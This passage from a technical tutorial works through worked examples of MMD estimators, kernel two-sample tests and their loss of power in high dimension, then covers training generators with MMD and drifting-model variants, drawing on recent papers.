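|---|---|---|
| Real with real | (1 + 1 + 0.6065 + 0.6065)/4 = 0.8033 | 0.6065 |
| Synthetic with synthetic | (1 + 1 + 0.1353 + 0.1353)/4 = 0.5677 | 0.1353 |
| Real with synthetic | (0.6065 + 0.0111 + 1 + 0.1353)/4 = 0.4382 | 0.4382 |
| Estimate of MMD² | 0.494 | −0.135 |

The biased estimate is the squared distance between the average feature vectors of the two samples, so it can never be negative. In this example the shared reading 1 cancels, which leaves ½(φ(0) − φ(3)), whose squared length is ¼(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.0111) = 0.494.

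The unbiased estimate of MMD² can be negative because it is not a squared length. Its average over repeated samples equals the true MMD², which is 0 when P and Q are identical, so in that case some samples must give negative values to balance the positive ones. A negative estimate gives no evidence that P and Q differ. Replacing negative estimates with 0 would reintroduce an upward bias.

### The upward bias of small samples

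With a Gaussian kernel every self-pair scores 1, which makes each sample look more tightly clustered than its distribution is. On average this raises the biased estimate by

(1/n)(1 − E k(x, x′)) + (1/m)(1 − E k(y, y′)).

Comparing two samples of 100 readings from the real instrument at bandwidth 1 gives an estimated discrepancy of 0.0085 on average, although the true value is 0.

Krimmel, Wiens and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Graph Generation via Autoregressive Noisy Filtration Modeling*, measured the effect on a trained generator of planar graphs (networks that can be drawn without crossing edges). They drew subsets of various sizes from 8,192 generated graphs and compared each subset with 256 test graphs, repeating this 64 times per size. For a measure based on the graphs' eigenvalues, the average biased estimate was 0.0047 with 32 generated graphs, 0.0026 with 64 and 0.0012 with 1,024.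 The generator was the same throughout, so its score improved nearly fourfold only because the sample grew.

Random variation was also large with few graphs. For a measure based on the number of edges at each node, the standard deviation across repeats was 0.00056 with 32 graphs and 0.00006 with 1,024. Earlier work often used about 40 graphs, and Krimmel and colleagues list benchmark results at that size in which five generators score between 0.0004 and 0.0007 on this measure. Those scores differ by less than the standard deviation at 32 graphs, so their order is weak evidence of which generator is better.

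The bias also affects training, because the term (1/m)(1 − E k(y, y′)) is smaller when the synthetic points are more alike. Suppose the real readings follow N(0, 1) and a generator can produce N(0, v) for any variance v. At bandwidth 1, the true MMD is lowest at v = 1, but the average biased estimate is lowest at v = 0.97 with batches of 64 and at v = 0.76 with batches of 8. A generator trained on the biased estimate with small batches would therefore learn to produce too little variety. The unbiased estimator avoids this problem.

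### Cheaper estimates

With n points from each source, both estimators need about 2n² kernel values, and each value takes on the order of d operations for points with d coordinates. That is 200 million kernel values when n is ten thousand and two trillion when n is a million.

The linear-time estimator uses each point only twice. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014), in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, write it as

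MMD²_l = (2/n) Σ [ k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(y₁, x₂) ],

where the sum runs over n/2 groups, and x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂ are the two real and two synthetic points in a group. It needs only 2n kernel values and no storage, and it is unbiased. But it depends on the order of the points. For the four readings above it gives −0.269 if the synthetic readings come in the order 1, 3 and exactly 0 if they come in the order 3, 1. The average of the two is −0.135, the unbiased estimate.

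Leaving out most of the pairs makes the estimate noisier. When P and Q are the same, the standard deviation of the linear-time estimate is about √n times that of the unbiased estimate from the same points. To match the precision of the unbiased estimate on n points, the linear-time estimate needs n² points and 2n² kernel values, about as many kernel values as the unbiased estimate uses. So for small differences the two estimators are about equally precise for the same amount of computation, but the linear-time one uses n times as much data, which makes it a poor choice when real data are scarce.

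#### Random Fourier features

We can use random Fourier features to compute the faster estimate that Wu and colleagues use, which samples frequencies instead of comparing all pairs of points. We draw L frequencies ω from the kernel's weighting Λ and map each point x to a vector of the 2L numbers cos(ω·x)/√L and sin(ω·x)/√L. The inner product of the vectors for x and y is the average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over the sampled frequencies, which approximates k(x, y). The estimate is the squared distance between the two samples' average vectors. Computing it takes time proportional to nLd, and the terms that pair a point with itself are easy to subtract because every vector has length 1.

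Sampling the frequencies adds a random error, whose size depends on where the two distributions differ. With L = 100 and unlimited data, this error is about 9% of the MMD² for the wide simulator at bandwidth 1. It is about 23% for the bunched simulator at bandwidth 0.1, because only 13% of the sampled frequencies fall within 1 of ±2π, where the bunching shows. A fixed set of frequencies is also not characteristic, since two distributions could agree at all of them and differ elsewhere. Drawing new frequencies at every training step avoids this problem.

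#### Nyström landmarks

The Nyström method uses r landmark points z₁, …, z_r, usually a random subset of the data. Let w be the list of the witness function's values at the landmarks, so that w_j is the average similarity of z_j to the real points minus its average similarity to the synthetic points. Let K be the r × r table of kernel values between landmarks. The approximation is

MMD² ≈ wᵀ K⁻¹ w,

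which takes about 2nr kernel values plus r³ operations to solve the linear system.

This projects the difference between the two average feature vectors onto the space spanned by the landmarks' feature vectors. A projection cannot be longer than the original vector, so the result never exceeds the biased estimate. With the four readings and landmarks at 0 and 3, the result is exact, at 0.494, because the difference between the averages is half of φ(0) − φ(3). A single landmark at 0 gives 0.244, and one at 1 gives 0.056. Landmarks should come from both datasets, because if a generator produces something that the real data lack, a set of purely real landmarks may have no point near it.

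### The permutation test

An estimate of 0.01 may reflect a real difference or just chance. A two-sample test decides which by comparing the estimate with the values that chance alone produces. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, give the usual procedure:

1. Compute the estimate on the real and synthetic samples.
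2. Pool all the points, shuffle them, call the first n "real" and the rest "synthetic", and compute the estimate again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times and find the value that only 5% of the shuffled estimates exceed.
4. Declare a difference if the original estimate is above that value.

The four readings can be split into two pairs in three ways. Two of the splits put one of the 1s with the 0 and the other with the 3, and each gives an estimate of −0.135. The third, {0, 3} against {1, 1}, gives 0.269. The three estimates average exactly 0. The original estimate is one of the two low values, so there is no evidence of a difference. With only three possible splits, the test could not have reached the 5% level for any data.

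If P and Q are the same, the test raises a false alarm at most about 5% of the time, whatever the kernel, sample size or dimension. But its power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists, can be low.

Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, count (n + m)²dB operations for a test with B shuffles, though storing and reusing the kernel values reduces this to about (n + m)²(d + B). They avoid shuffling by dividing the unbiased estimate by an estimate of its standard deviation. In a fixed dimension the distribution of this ratio depends on P, so no single table of thresholds works for every P. They prove that when the sample sizes and the dimension all grow, the ratio's distribution approaches the standard normal under fairly mild conditions, so the ratio can be compared with 1.64.

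Their formula for the variance has a practical consequence for synthetic data. If P = Q, the variance of the unbiased estimate is

[ 2/(n(n − 1)) + 4/(nm) + 2/(m(m − 1)) ] × V,

where V is the variance of the part of k(x, x′) that depends on both points jointly. With 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic points, the bracket is about 8 in a million. With 1,000 real and unlimited synthetic points, it is 2 in a million. Free synthetic data can therefore halve the standard deviation, and after that only more real data help.

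### Estimation error and power

The error of the MMD estimate has a bound that does not depend on the dimension d. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the mean squared distance between μ_P and the average feature vector of n real points is (1 − E k(x, x′))/n, which is at most 1/n. The same bound holds for n synthetic points. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two sample averages differs from the true MMD by at most the sum of the two errors, which is at most 2/√n on average.

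With 10,000 points from each source, the estimated MMD is within 0.02 of the truth on average, whether the data have one coordinate or a million. Gretton and colleagues proved a stronger version, which holds with high probability. Reddi and colleagues argue that results like this wrongly led people to believe that kernel tests work well in high dimension. The MMD can shrink as the dimension grows, so an error of 0.02 can be large compared with the MMD.

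#### A shift in one coordinate

Let P be N(0, I) in d dimensions, and let Q be the same distribution with the mean of the first coordinate moved from 0 to 1. The other d − 1 coordinates carry no information about the difference. For every d, the KL divergence is 0.5, and the best possible discriminator, which uses only the first coordinate, is right 69% of the time.

Use a Gaussian kernel with σ² = 2d, which is the average squared distance between two points and so close to what the median heuristic would choose. From a formula that Reddi and colleagues derive,

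MMD² = 2 (σ²/(σ² + 2))^(d/2) × (1 − exp(−1/(2(σ² + 2)))).

The table compares this with the standard deviation the unbiased estimate would have if P and Q were the same, for 64 points from each source.

| Dimension d | MMD² | Standard deviation at n = 64 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.166 | 0.0093 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.0040 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.0030 | 0.0013 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.00030 | 0.00042 | 0.7 |

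In 1,000 dimensions the noise exceeds the signal. The biased estimate measures the difference even less accurately, because its average error at this batch size is about 0.012, forty times the true MMD².

Why does this happen? In 1,000 dimensions the squared distance between two random points is about 2,000, give or take 89. Moving Q by 1 raises the average squared distance between a real and a synthetic point to 2,001. The kernel values are almost all the same too, 0.607 give or take 0.014. Over so narrow a range the exponential is nearly a straight line. Because ‖x − x′‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2 x·x′, the only part of the kernel that depends on both points jointly is then approximately

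0.607 × x·x′/(2d) = 0.303 x·x′/d.

The Gaussian kernel has turned into a linear kernel, which compares only means. This gives both quantities in the table for large d:

- The signal is the squared distance between the means times 0.303/d, which is 0.303/d.
- The inner product x·x′ has standard deviation √d, so the joint part of the kernel has standard deviation 0.303/√d. Multiplying by √8/n, from the variance formula, gives a noise of 0.858/(n√d).

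Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, have a general variance formula that gives the same 0.858. Dividing the signal by the noise gives

ratio = n / √(8d).

The sample size n must grow as √d to keep the ratio, and therefore the power, constant. A kernel test at the 5% level detects the difference half the time when the ratio is about 1.64, which takes 147 points from each source in 1,000 dimensions and 465 in 10,000. With 64 points in 1,000 dimensions, its power is about 18%. A test of the first coordinate alone would almost never miss the difference with 64 points, since the two sample means would be 1 apart on average with a standard deviation of 0.18. However, choosing that test requires knowing in advance which coordinate differs.

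For the linear-time estimator, Ramdas and colleagues derive the power exactly in the limit of large n and d. For a shift of length 1 it is

Φ( √n / √(8d + 8) − 1.64 ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here n must grow as d. In 1,000 dimensions, half the differences are detectable only with about 21,700 points from each source, roughly the square of 147.

Changing the bandwidth does not stop the test from losing power as the dimension grows. A wider Gaussian kernel shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, and Ramdas and colleagues prove that the power of their test is the same for every bandwidth of order √d or more. Reddi and colleagues tried bandwidths from 1 to d in simulations with this shift, and power fell with dimension for all of them. Much narrower kernels did worse.

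#### Which differences are a fair test

In some published simulations, kernel tests kept their power as the dimension rose, while in others they lost it quickly. Reddi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of Q. If the mean shifts by 1 in every coordinate, the KL divergence is d/2, so each added dimension makes the two distributions easier to tell apart. The ratio is then n√(d/8), which rises with d. They propose holding the KL divergence fixed as the dimension grows, so that the problem stays equally hard in principle.

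Which case applies to synthetic data is an empirical question. If a generator's images are all slightly off in thousands of features, the error resembles the shift in every coordinate, and high dimension makes it easier to detect. A generator that gets only one attribute wrong is closer to the shift in one coordinate. The fixed-KL rule is a good way to compare tests, but it doesn't describe how generators fail.

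Training can still succeed when a single batch has low power, because the errors of the unbiased estimate largely cancel over many steps. Averaged over 1,000 batches of 64 new points, the estimate of a fixed MMD² of 0.0003 would have a standard deviation of only 0.000013. That requires 64,000 real examples, however. Reusing a small real dataset doesn't remove the error due to its limited size.

### What a kernel test still detects in high dimension

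A shift in the mean is the easiest difference to detect with a kernel that has become almost linear. Differences in variances, correlations or the shape of the distribution affect the discrepancy only through the slight curvature that remains in the exponential.

Yan and Zhang worked out how much of this a test can detect. They consider kernels that depend on ‖x − y‖²/d, which covers Gaussian and Laplace kernels at the usual bandwidths and the energy distance. They assume that each data point is a linear mixture of independent variables and that the variance is spread over a number of directions proportional to d. They then expand the kernel in powers of the deviation of ‖x − y‖²/d from its average. Each further power brings in higher moments of the data (averages of products of more coordinates) and also an extra factor that shrinks with d. The result is a ladder:

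| If the sample size grows more slowly than | The test mainly detects differences in |
|---|---|
| d^(1/2) | Means and total variance |
| d^(3/2) | Means and covariances |
| d^(7/2) | The first four moments |

These growth rates leave out constants, but the powers of d differ greatly. For d = 1,000, they are about 32, 32,000 and 32 billion. Gao and Shao report similar findings from earlier work. When the dimension is far larger than the sample, a permutation test with MMD or the energy distance responds mainly to the means and the sum of the variances. It can miss any difference between distributions whose individual coordinates have the same distributions. In their own analysis, Gao and Shao find that the test can also detect differences in covariances and higher-order features when the dimension is only moderately high relative to the sample.

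Two examples in 1,000 dimensions, with the same kernel as before, give a sense of the numbers. Suppose first that the real features come in 500 pairs with a correlation of 0.5 within each pair, and that the generator gets every mean and variance right but makes all the features independent. When the means and total variances agree, the leading part of MMD² in Yan and Zhang's expansion is

(2/d²) f″ × (sum of squared differences between the two covariance matrices),

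where f″ is the second derivative of the kernel, here 0.038. This comes to 0.000019. With 64 points from each source the noise is 0.00042, more than twenty times larger. Detecting the fault half the time would take about 2,400 points from each source.

Suppose that the data are readings from 1,000 independent instruments and that the simulator simulates 999 of them correctly. For the remaining instrument, it has the same fault as the wide simulator, a variance of 4 instead of 1. The signal is about 1/d², or one in a million, and detecting it half the time takes about 44,000 points from each source. The shift in the mean took 147, although the two faults have KL divergences of the same order.

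If all 1,000 simulated instruments instead had the bunched simulator's fault, the KL divergence would be about 690, and a good discriminator would make practically no errors. The kernel test would not detect the fault, because the bunched readings have almost exactly the same low moments as the real ones.

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so the true MMD is above zero in all three cases, but it is too far below the noise to detect with a sample of ordinary size.

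### Ways to recover power

#### Fewer directions

The √d in these results comes from assuming that every coordinate varies independently. For data with covariance matrix Σ, and a shift δ in the mean, the same approximation gives

ratio = n ‖δ‖² / √(8 tr Σ²),

where tr Σ² is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. With d independent coordinates of variance 1, this sum is d. If the data have 1,000 coordinates but vary in only 20 directions, with variance 1 in each, the sum is 20, and a shift of 1 within those directions takes about 20 points to detect, as against 147. The constant directions add nothing to any distance, so the test behaves exactly as it would in 20 dimensions. This intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data actually vary, is what counts for the kernel, and for images it is thought to be far lower than the number of pixels.

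By the same formula, a single noisy feature can make shifts in other features harder to detect. If one of 1,000 independent features has a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have 1, the sum of squared variances is about 11,000 instead of 1,000, and detecting a shift of 1 in another feature takes about 490 points instead of 147. Rescaling the features, or dropping those the learner doesn't use, can therefore help as much as tripling the sample.

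#### Several kernels

Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's test combines MMD estimates from several kernels. Given enough data, it detects any fixed difference, and in their simulations it outperformed single-kernel tests across a range of dimensions. They set the threshold with a multiplier bootstrap, which applies random weights to the kernel values already computed and takes less computation than shuffling the data.

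In the high-dimensional theory, all wide Gaussian kernels have the same power against a pure shift in the mean, so combining them doesn't help. Combining them can, in principle, help detect differences in covariance. At large d, the noise in every wide-kernel estimate comes mostly from the same linear term x·x′, and a weighted difference of two estimates can cancel that term and leave the part that depends on covariances. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's statistic allows this cancellation if there are enough data to estimate the covariances between the estimates accurately.

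#### What no test can do

Minimax theory asks how small a difference the best possible test could still reliably detect in the worst case. Suppose that P and Q have densities with s derivatives and that we measure the difference between the densities by its root-mean-square size, ρ. The smallest detectable ρ then shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2s/(4s + d)).

For s = 2, halving the smallest detectable difference takes about 5 times as much data in one dimension, 23 times as much in ten dimensions and over 100 million times as much in 100. A Gaussian-kernel test can achieve this rate, but only with a bandwidth that shrinks as n^(−2/(4s + d)). A bandwidth set to the median distance does not shrink this way, because the median distance converges to a fixed value as the sample grows. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya extend their combined test to such shrinking bandwidths and show that its threshold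 then comes from the standard chi-squared table.

This follows from guarding against every smooth difference at once. The shift in the mean needed only √d because it appears entirely in the simplest feature of the data. In practice, a test in high dimension has to assume what kind of difference to expect, and the choice of encoder and kernel determines that assumption.

### Distributions that shift-invariant kernels cannot separate

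For some pairs of distributions, no choice of bandwidth or kernel shape helps. In *Universality and kernel-adaptive training for classically trained, quantum-deployed generative models*, Kurkin, Shen and colleagues (2025) study generators of bit strings that an ordinary computer can train by minimising MMD but that need a quantum computer to produce samples. Their MMD results apply to any generator of bit strings.

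Suppose a kernel on strings of b bits depends only on which bits differ between x and y. MMD² is then a weighted average over subsets of the bits, where the subsets play the role of frequencies and the kernel determines the weights. For each subset, MMD² compares the probability of an even number of 1s in the subset under P and under Q.

Suppose real strings of b bits always contain an even number of 1s and are otherwise random, while the synthetic strings are completely random. Half of the synthetic strings could never occur in the real data. But any smaller, nonempty subset of the bits has an even number of 1s exactly half the time in both datasets, so the distributions differ only on the full set of bits. A Gaussian kernel gives the full set a weight of at most 2^(−b), so MMD² can be no larger than that, which is about 0.000015 for 16 bits. A kernel that puts substantial weight on the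 full set would detect the difference easily.

Kurkin and colleagues turned this into a training method in which a second model adjusts the weights to maximize the MMD while the generator is trained to reduce it. They tested it on strings of 12, 14 and 16 bits with hidden even-count rules of this sort, each involving more than half of the bits. At all three lengths, the generator ended closer to the true distribution than one trained with a fixed Gaussian kernel, and the advantage grew with the length. At 16 bits, training with the Gaussian kernel stalled. Because they designed the data to defeat Gaussian kernels, the experiment shows that the failure and its remedy are real, but not how common either is.

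They also prove that adaptation has a limit. For long enough strings, some pairs of distributions with no strings in common have an MMD of at most 2^(−cb), for some constant c > 0, under every bounded characteristic kernel of this type. The gradient for training the generator vanishes along with the MMD.

One way to construct such a pair is to split all possible strings into two halves at random and let P be uniform on one half and Q on the other. With 20 bits, the squared difference on a typical subset of bits is about 0.000004, and even a kernel concentrated on the subset where P and Q differ most gives an MMD² of only about 0.0001. With 100 bits, that MMD² is less than 10⁻²⁷.

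A kernel outside this class, such as one built on a network that identifies which half each string belongs to, would separate the two distributions perfectly. But the split follows no pattern, so the network would have to memorise it, and there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits. Kurkin and colleagues note that such distributions are artificial and that MMD with an adapted kernel can still tell many real distributions apart. Real data have patterns, and an encoder trained on similar data is likely to respond to some of them.

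## Training a generator to minimise the discrepancy

An estimate of MMD² can also serve as a training loss, because it changes smoothly as the synthetic points move. If the generator is also differentiable, its weights can be trained by backpropagating the gradient through the points. For about ten years this method produced only small, flawed images. In 2026 it began to produce some of the best one-step image generators, mostly because of better feature spaces and larger samples.

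### The training loop

Let G_θ be a generator with weights θ that turns a random vector z, the noise, into a synthetic example. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw m noise vectors z₁, …, z_m from a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal.
2. Generate m synthetic examples G_θ(z₁), …, G_θ(z_m).
3. Pass them and a batch of n real examples through a frozen encoder. Call the resulting feature vectors y_i for synthetic examples and x_j for real ones.
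4. Estimate MMD². The average similarity of real points to one another does not depend on θ, so the loss can leave it out: L = (1/m(m − 1)) Σ k(y_i, y_j) − (2/nm) Σ k(y_i, x_j), where the first sum runs over i ≠ j.
5. Backpropagate through the kernel, the encoder and the generator, and adjust θ to reduce L. The encoder's own weights stay fixed.

Step 5 cannot be used with simulators whose code has no usable derivatives. It is also awkward for diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many passes through a network, because backpropagation would have to go through every pass. Most of the work therefore concerns one-step generators, which need only a single pass.

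### Attraction and repulsion

The gradient on a single synthetic point has a simple form. For a Gaussian kernel, the derivative of k(y, x) with respect to y is k(y, x)(x − y)/σ². If we ignore the difference between m and m − 1, gradient descent moves each synthetic point y in the direction

V(y) = (1/σ²) [ average of k(y, x_j)(x_j − y) − average of k(y, y_j)(y_j − y) ].

The first average pulls y towards the real points and the second pushes it away from the other synthetic points. V is the slope of the witness function. The pull and push fade within a few bandwidths.

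In the earlier example, the real readings are 0 and 1, the synthetic readings are 1 and 3, and σ = 1. The effects of the real and synthetic readings at 1 on the synthetic reading at 3 cancel, leaving only the weak pull of the real reading at 0, so V = −0.017. For the synthetic reading at 1, V = −0.44. The synthetic reading at 3 therefore moves 26 times less, even though it is further from the real data.

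A generator cannot move its points independently, because each weight affects many of them. Let J_i be the matrix of derivatives of y_i with respect to the weights θ. Gradient descent then changes θ in the direction of the average of J_iᵀ V(y_i). Several newer methods keep this formula and replace only V.

### Moment matching networks and MMD GANs

The method began as a simplification of the generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, the generator trains alongside a discriminator that learns to distinguish generated samples from real data, and the two have to stay in balance. Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani (2015), in *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization*, replaced the discriminator with MMD. The best witness function for MMD has a formula, so only the generator needs training. Li, Swersky and Zemel independently proposed the same idea under the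 name generative moment matching networks.

Dziugaite and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a Gaussian kernel on the pixels and batches of 500. A million iterations took about five hours, compared with seven and a half for a GAN. The digits had visible artefacts, but the method beat the GAN on the usual score of the time, the likelihood of the test images under a smoothed density fitted to the generated images. The researchers pointed out that this comparison favoured their method, because MMD² is a squared difference between two smoothed densities.

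MMD GANs, introduced in 2017, put a trainable network inside the kernel. That network learns to increase MMD while the generator learns to reduce it, so the kernel adapts to the generator's current faults. This brings back the two-player game that training with a fixed kernel avoids.

Generators trained with a fixed kernel had little success beyond small datasets such as MNIST. Distances between pixels are a poor measure of similarity in content, and in high dimensions the discrepancy estimated from a batch of ordinary size is mostly noise. These generators are also hard to optimise.

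### Why gradient descent on MMD can stall

Mixing a little of P into Q would always reduce MMD, because μ_Q would move straight towards μ_P. But a generator can only move its points, and when points move, MMD² is not a convex function of the distribution, even if the real data are normal (Chen, 2026, *MiniMMD*). Descent can therefore stop at a distribution that does not match P.

With a narrow bandwidth, a stray synthetic point many bandwidths from the real data is barely pulled towards it. A wide bandwidth pulls the point in but makes the discrepancy less sensitive to fine differences between the two datasets. One compromise is to start with a wide bandwidth and narrow it during training.

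Kang, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Gradient Flow Perspective on Minimum MMD Estimation* on points that move freely in the plane towards a mixture of eight normal distributions. With a fixed bandwidth of 0.1, some points stayed stuck near the centre. When the bandwidth started at 10 and shrank by 0.01% per step until it reached 0.1, the final MMD was lower. At first, the MMD at bandwidth 0.1 fell more slowly than with the fixed bandwidth, because the early steps minimise the MMD at a larger bandwidth. It became lower only as the bandwidth came close to 0.1.

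They also prove that MMD goes to zero under this scheme if the step sizes shrink slowly enough and if, at every step,

(σ_t/σ)^d × (average squared slope of the witness at the synthetic points) ≥ C × MMD²,

where σ_t is the current bandwidth, σ the final one and C a positive constant. This comes close to assuming that descent does not stall. What the theorem adds is the first factor, which exceeds 1 while the bandwidth is still wide and so makes the condition easier to meet. In the experiment the condition held, with C = 0.01, until the final stage.

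#### Preconditioning

Narrowing the bandwidth does not remove the problems caused by the generator's weights. Suppose a generator produces y = a + 100bz, with weights a and b, and the points should move by α + βz. Plain gradient descent changes a in proportion to α and b in proportion to 100β, so the points move in proportion to α + 10,000βz. A step size small enough for the spread is then 10,000 times too small for the mean.

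Kang and colleagues instead choose the change in θ that comes closest, in least squares, to moving every point by V. The result is

Δθ = (average of JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹ × (average of JᵀV),

where λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. In the example this moves the points by almost exactly α + βz.

They tried the two changes together on small simulators. When recovering the starting populations of a predator–prey model from a poor initial guess, their method succeeded and plain gradient descent failed within the allotted steps. They also tested whether a model of two interacting genes could have produced the data, which means finding the parameters with the lowest MMD. From a single starting point, their method detected a wrong model 83% of the time, compared with 28% for plain descent. Plain descent reached 60% with the best of 400 starts. Of the two changes, narrowing the bandwidth mattered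 more for the predator–prey model, and preconditioning mattered more for a four-parameter distribution with skew and heavy tails.

Preconditioning does not carry over directly to image generators. The matrix JᵀJ has one row and one column per weight, so a generator with 133 million weights would need nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ entries. Some methods avoid writing out the matrix, but Kang and colleagues did not test them. Preconditioning also cannot help where the plain gradient is exactly zero, because the preconditioned gradient is then zero too.

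### Drifting models

The method returned to large-scale image generation with Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*. Their field is

V(y) = Σ a_j x_j − Σ b_j y_j,

with a_j = k(y, x_j) / Σ k(y, x_l), b_j = k(y, y_j) / Σ k(y, y_l) and k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖/τ), the Laplace kernel. In words, it is the average of the real points near y minus the average of the synthetic points near y. The training procedure computes y + V(y), holds it fixed as a target and moves the generator's output towards it by least squares. The change in θ then has the same form as before, an average of J_iᵀ V(y_i).

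The normalisation is the difference from MMD. MMD divides the sum of the pulls by the number of points, and drifting divides it by their total similarity to y. With a Gaussian kernel, the comparison is exact. Let p̂ and q̂ be the real and synthetic densities after blurring with normal noise of standard deviation σ. Then

- the MMD field is proportional to ∇p̂ − ∇q̂
- the drifting field equals σ² (∇log p̂ − ∇log q̂)

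Because ∇log p̂ is ∇p̂ divided by p̂, the drifting field does not fade where data are sparse.

For the simulated instrument with σ = 1, blurring raises the variance of the real readings from 1 to 2 and that of the synthetic readings from 4 to 5, so the drifting field at a reading t is −t/2 + t/5 = −0.3t. Every reading moves inwards, including those beyond 3.0 that MMD pushes outwards. A synthetic reading at 4 moves inwards by 1.2 in one drifting step, whereas the MMD field there points outwards with size 0.05. Three full drifting steps reduce the standard deviation of the synthetic readings from 2 to 1.4, then to 1.17 and 1.08.

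#### What the normalisation gives up

If the kernel is characteristic, MMD is zero only when the synthetic and real distributions match, but in general a zero drifting field does not guarantee a match. Stéphanovitch and Aamari (2026) also prove, in *Convergence rates for generative drifting flows*, that the Gaussian drifting field is not the gradient of any smooth loss defined on the synthetic distribution.

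For the Gaussian kernel, a field that is zero everywhere implies that the two distributions match. If ∇log p̂ = ∇log q̂, then log p̂ and log q̂ differ by a constant, which must be 0 because both densities integrate to 1. The blurred densities are therefore equal, and so are the original distributions, because blurring with normal noise never makes two different distributions equal. Deng and colleagues use the Laplace kernel, for which they prove this only when both distributions are normal, and the general case is open.

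The converse, that the field vanishes when P = Q, follows from the formula, and training depends on it. When Deng and colleagues deliberately broke this property by multiplying the attraction by 1.5, FID rose from 8.46 to 41.05. (FID is the squared Fréchet distance between features of real and generated images from the InceptionV3 classifier, and lower is better.) With attraction alone, FID was 177.14, because no repulsion kept the synthetic points apart.

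He, Khangaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Sinkhorn-Drifting Generative Models*, change the weights to close the gap. In drifting, the weights a_j sum to 1 for each synthetic point, but nothing controls the total weight on each real point, so some real points may attract the synthetic points only weakly. They alternately rescale the rows and columns of the table of weights, as in the Sinkhorn algorithm, until every real point carries the same total weight. Stopping after one rescaling gives the original drifting field. The full version follows the gradient of a Sinkhorn divergence. A zero field then implies that the synthetic and real distributions match, provided their densities are smooth and positive on a bounded, connected region.

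The rescaling helped most when τ was small. On a dataset of faces, at the smallest τ tested, it reduced average FID from 187.7 to 37.1. On MNIST the generator produced every digit at every τ. The rescaling makes training take longer, but generation requires the same amount of compute.

#### Where the improvement came from

Deng and colleagues trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. They started from a reconstruction of a moment matching network and added their changes one at a time, keeping the data, generator and numbers of samples the same.

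| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| MMD gradient on compressed image codes | 214.6 |
| MMD gradient on encoder features at several scales | 18.61 |
| The same, with the size of the drift normalised and with guidance | 10.72 |
| The same, with normalised kernel weights (drifting) | 8.46 |

Comparing samples in the feature space of a good encoder made by far the largest difference. The method in the second row is still a form of MMD because, without the normalisation, weights of exp(−r/τ) at distance r give, up to a constant, the gradient of an MMD with kernel (1 + r/τ) exp(−r/τ). Normalising the kernel weights, which distinguishes drifting from MMD, reduced FID by a further fifth.

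Guidance is a deliberate mismatch. It adds real images of all classes to the points that repel, so that the generator moves away from what the classes have in common. If P_c is the real distribution of class c and P the distribution of all classes together, the target becomes

αP_c − (α − 1)P,

where α ≥ 1 sets the strength. At α = 1 the target is P_c itself. At larger α the generator should produce typical members of the class more often than they occur and borderline ones less often, which may be unwelcome in a training set. The best model had its lowest FID at α = 1. Training with no guidance at all raised FID from 8.46 to 15.99 with the default encoder, but only from 3.36 to 4.04 with the strongest.

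Using a wider encoder, pretrained for longer on the same images and then fine-tuned to classify them, cut FID from 8.46 to 3.36. With this encoder, a larger generator given about thirteen times as much training reached 1.54, the lowest for any one-step generator in the paper's comparison. FID uses features from an ImageNet classifier, so an encoder trained on ImageNet labels might have an unfair advantage. Any such advantage was small, since the same generator reached 1.72 without the label fine-tuning.

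Deng and colleagues could not get the method to work on ImageNet without an encoder. They explain that all points in the raw space may be so far apart that the kernel is nearly flat, and that the error in a field estimated from one batch grows quickly with the dimension. The method needed no encoder for robot control, where the outputs are short lists of numbers, and it roughly matched a diffusion model that takes 100 steps.

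Each step compared generated and real images within a class, and the number of images per class also had a clear effect. With 64 generated images per class, FID was 20.43 using one real image for comparison, 10.39 using 16 and 8.46 using 64. With the total fixed at 4,096 generated images, FID was 11.82 for 512 classes of 8 images and 8.46 for 64 classes of 64, so adding images per class helped more than adding classes.

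### What a fixed bandwidth cannot correct

More samples do not help if the kernel bandwidth makes the discrepancy insensitive to the mismatch between generated and real data. Stéphanovitch and Aamari study drifting with unlimited data, a perfect generator and no optimisation error, so any slowness comes from the drift field.

A small ripple shows the mechanism. Suppose the real density is flat and the synthetic density has a slight ripple of frequency ω on top. The Gaussian blur multiplies the ripple by exp(−σ²ω²/2), and the field then shrinks it at a rate of

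σ²ω² exp(−σ²ω²/2)

per step. (The MMD field has the same form here, because the density it leaves out is constant.) Take a ripple of period 1, like that of the bunched simulator. At σ = 1 the rate is about one in ten million, so the ripple would take some ten million steps to fall to 37% of its size. At σ = 0.1 it takes about three. But at σ = 0.1 a ripple of period 100 takes about 25,000 steps, which a bandwidth of 10 would reduce to three.

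Real data have structure at many scales, and no single bandwidth suits all of them. Stéphanovitch and Aamari prove this for the full dynamics, not only for small ripples. For a class of targets with smoothness β on a periodic domain, they show that the worst-case KL divergence after time t is at least of order (log t)^(−β) for the Gaussian kernel. With β = 2, t must be raised to its tenth power to reduce this bound by a factor of 100. For the Laplace kernel, the bound falls as a power of t, which is still slow but much faster than for the Gaussian.

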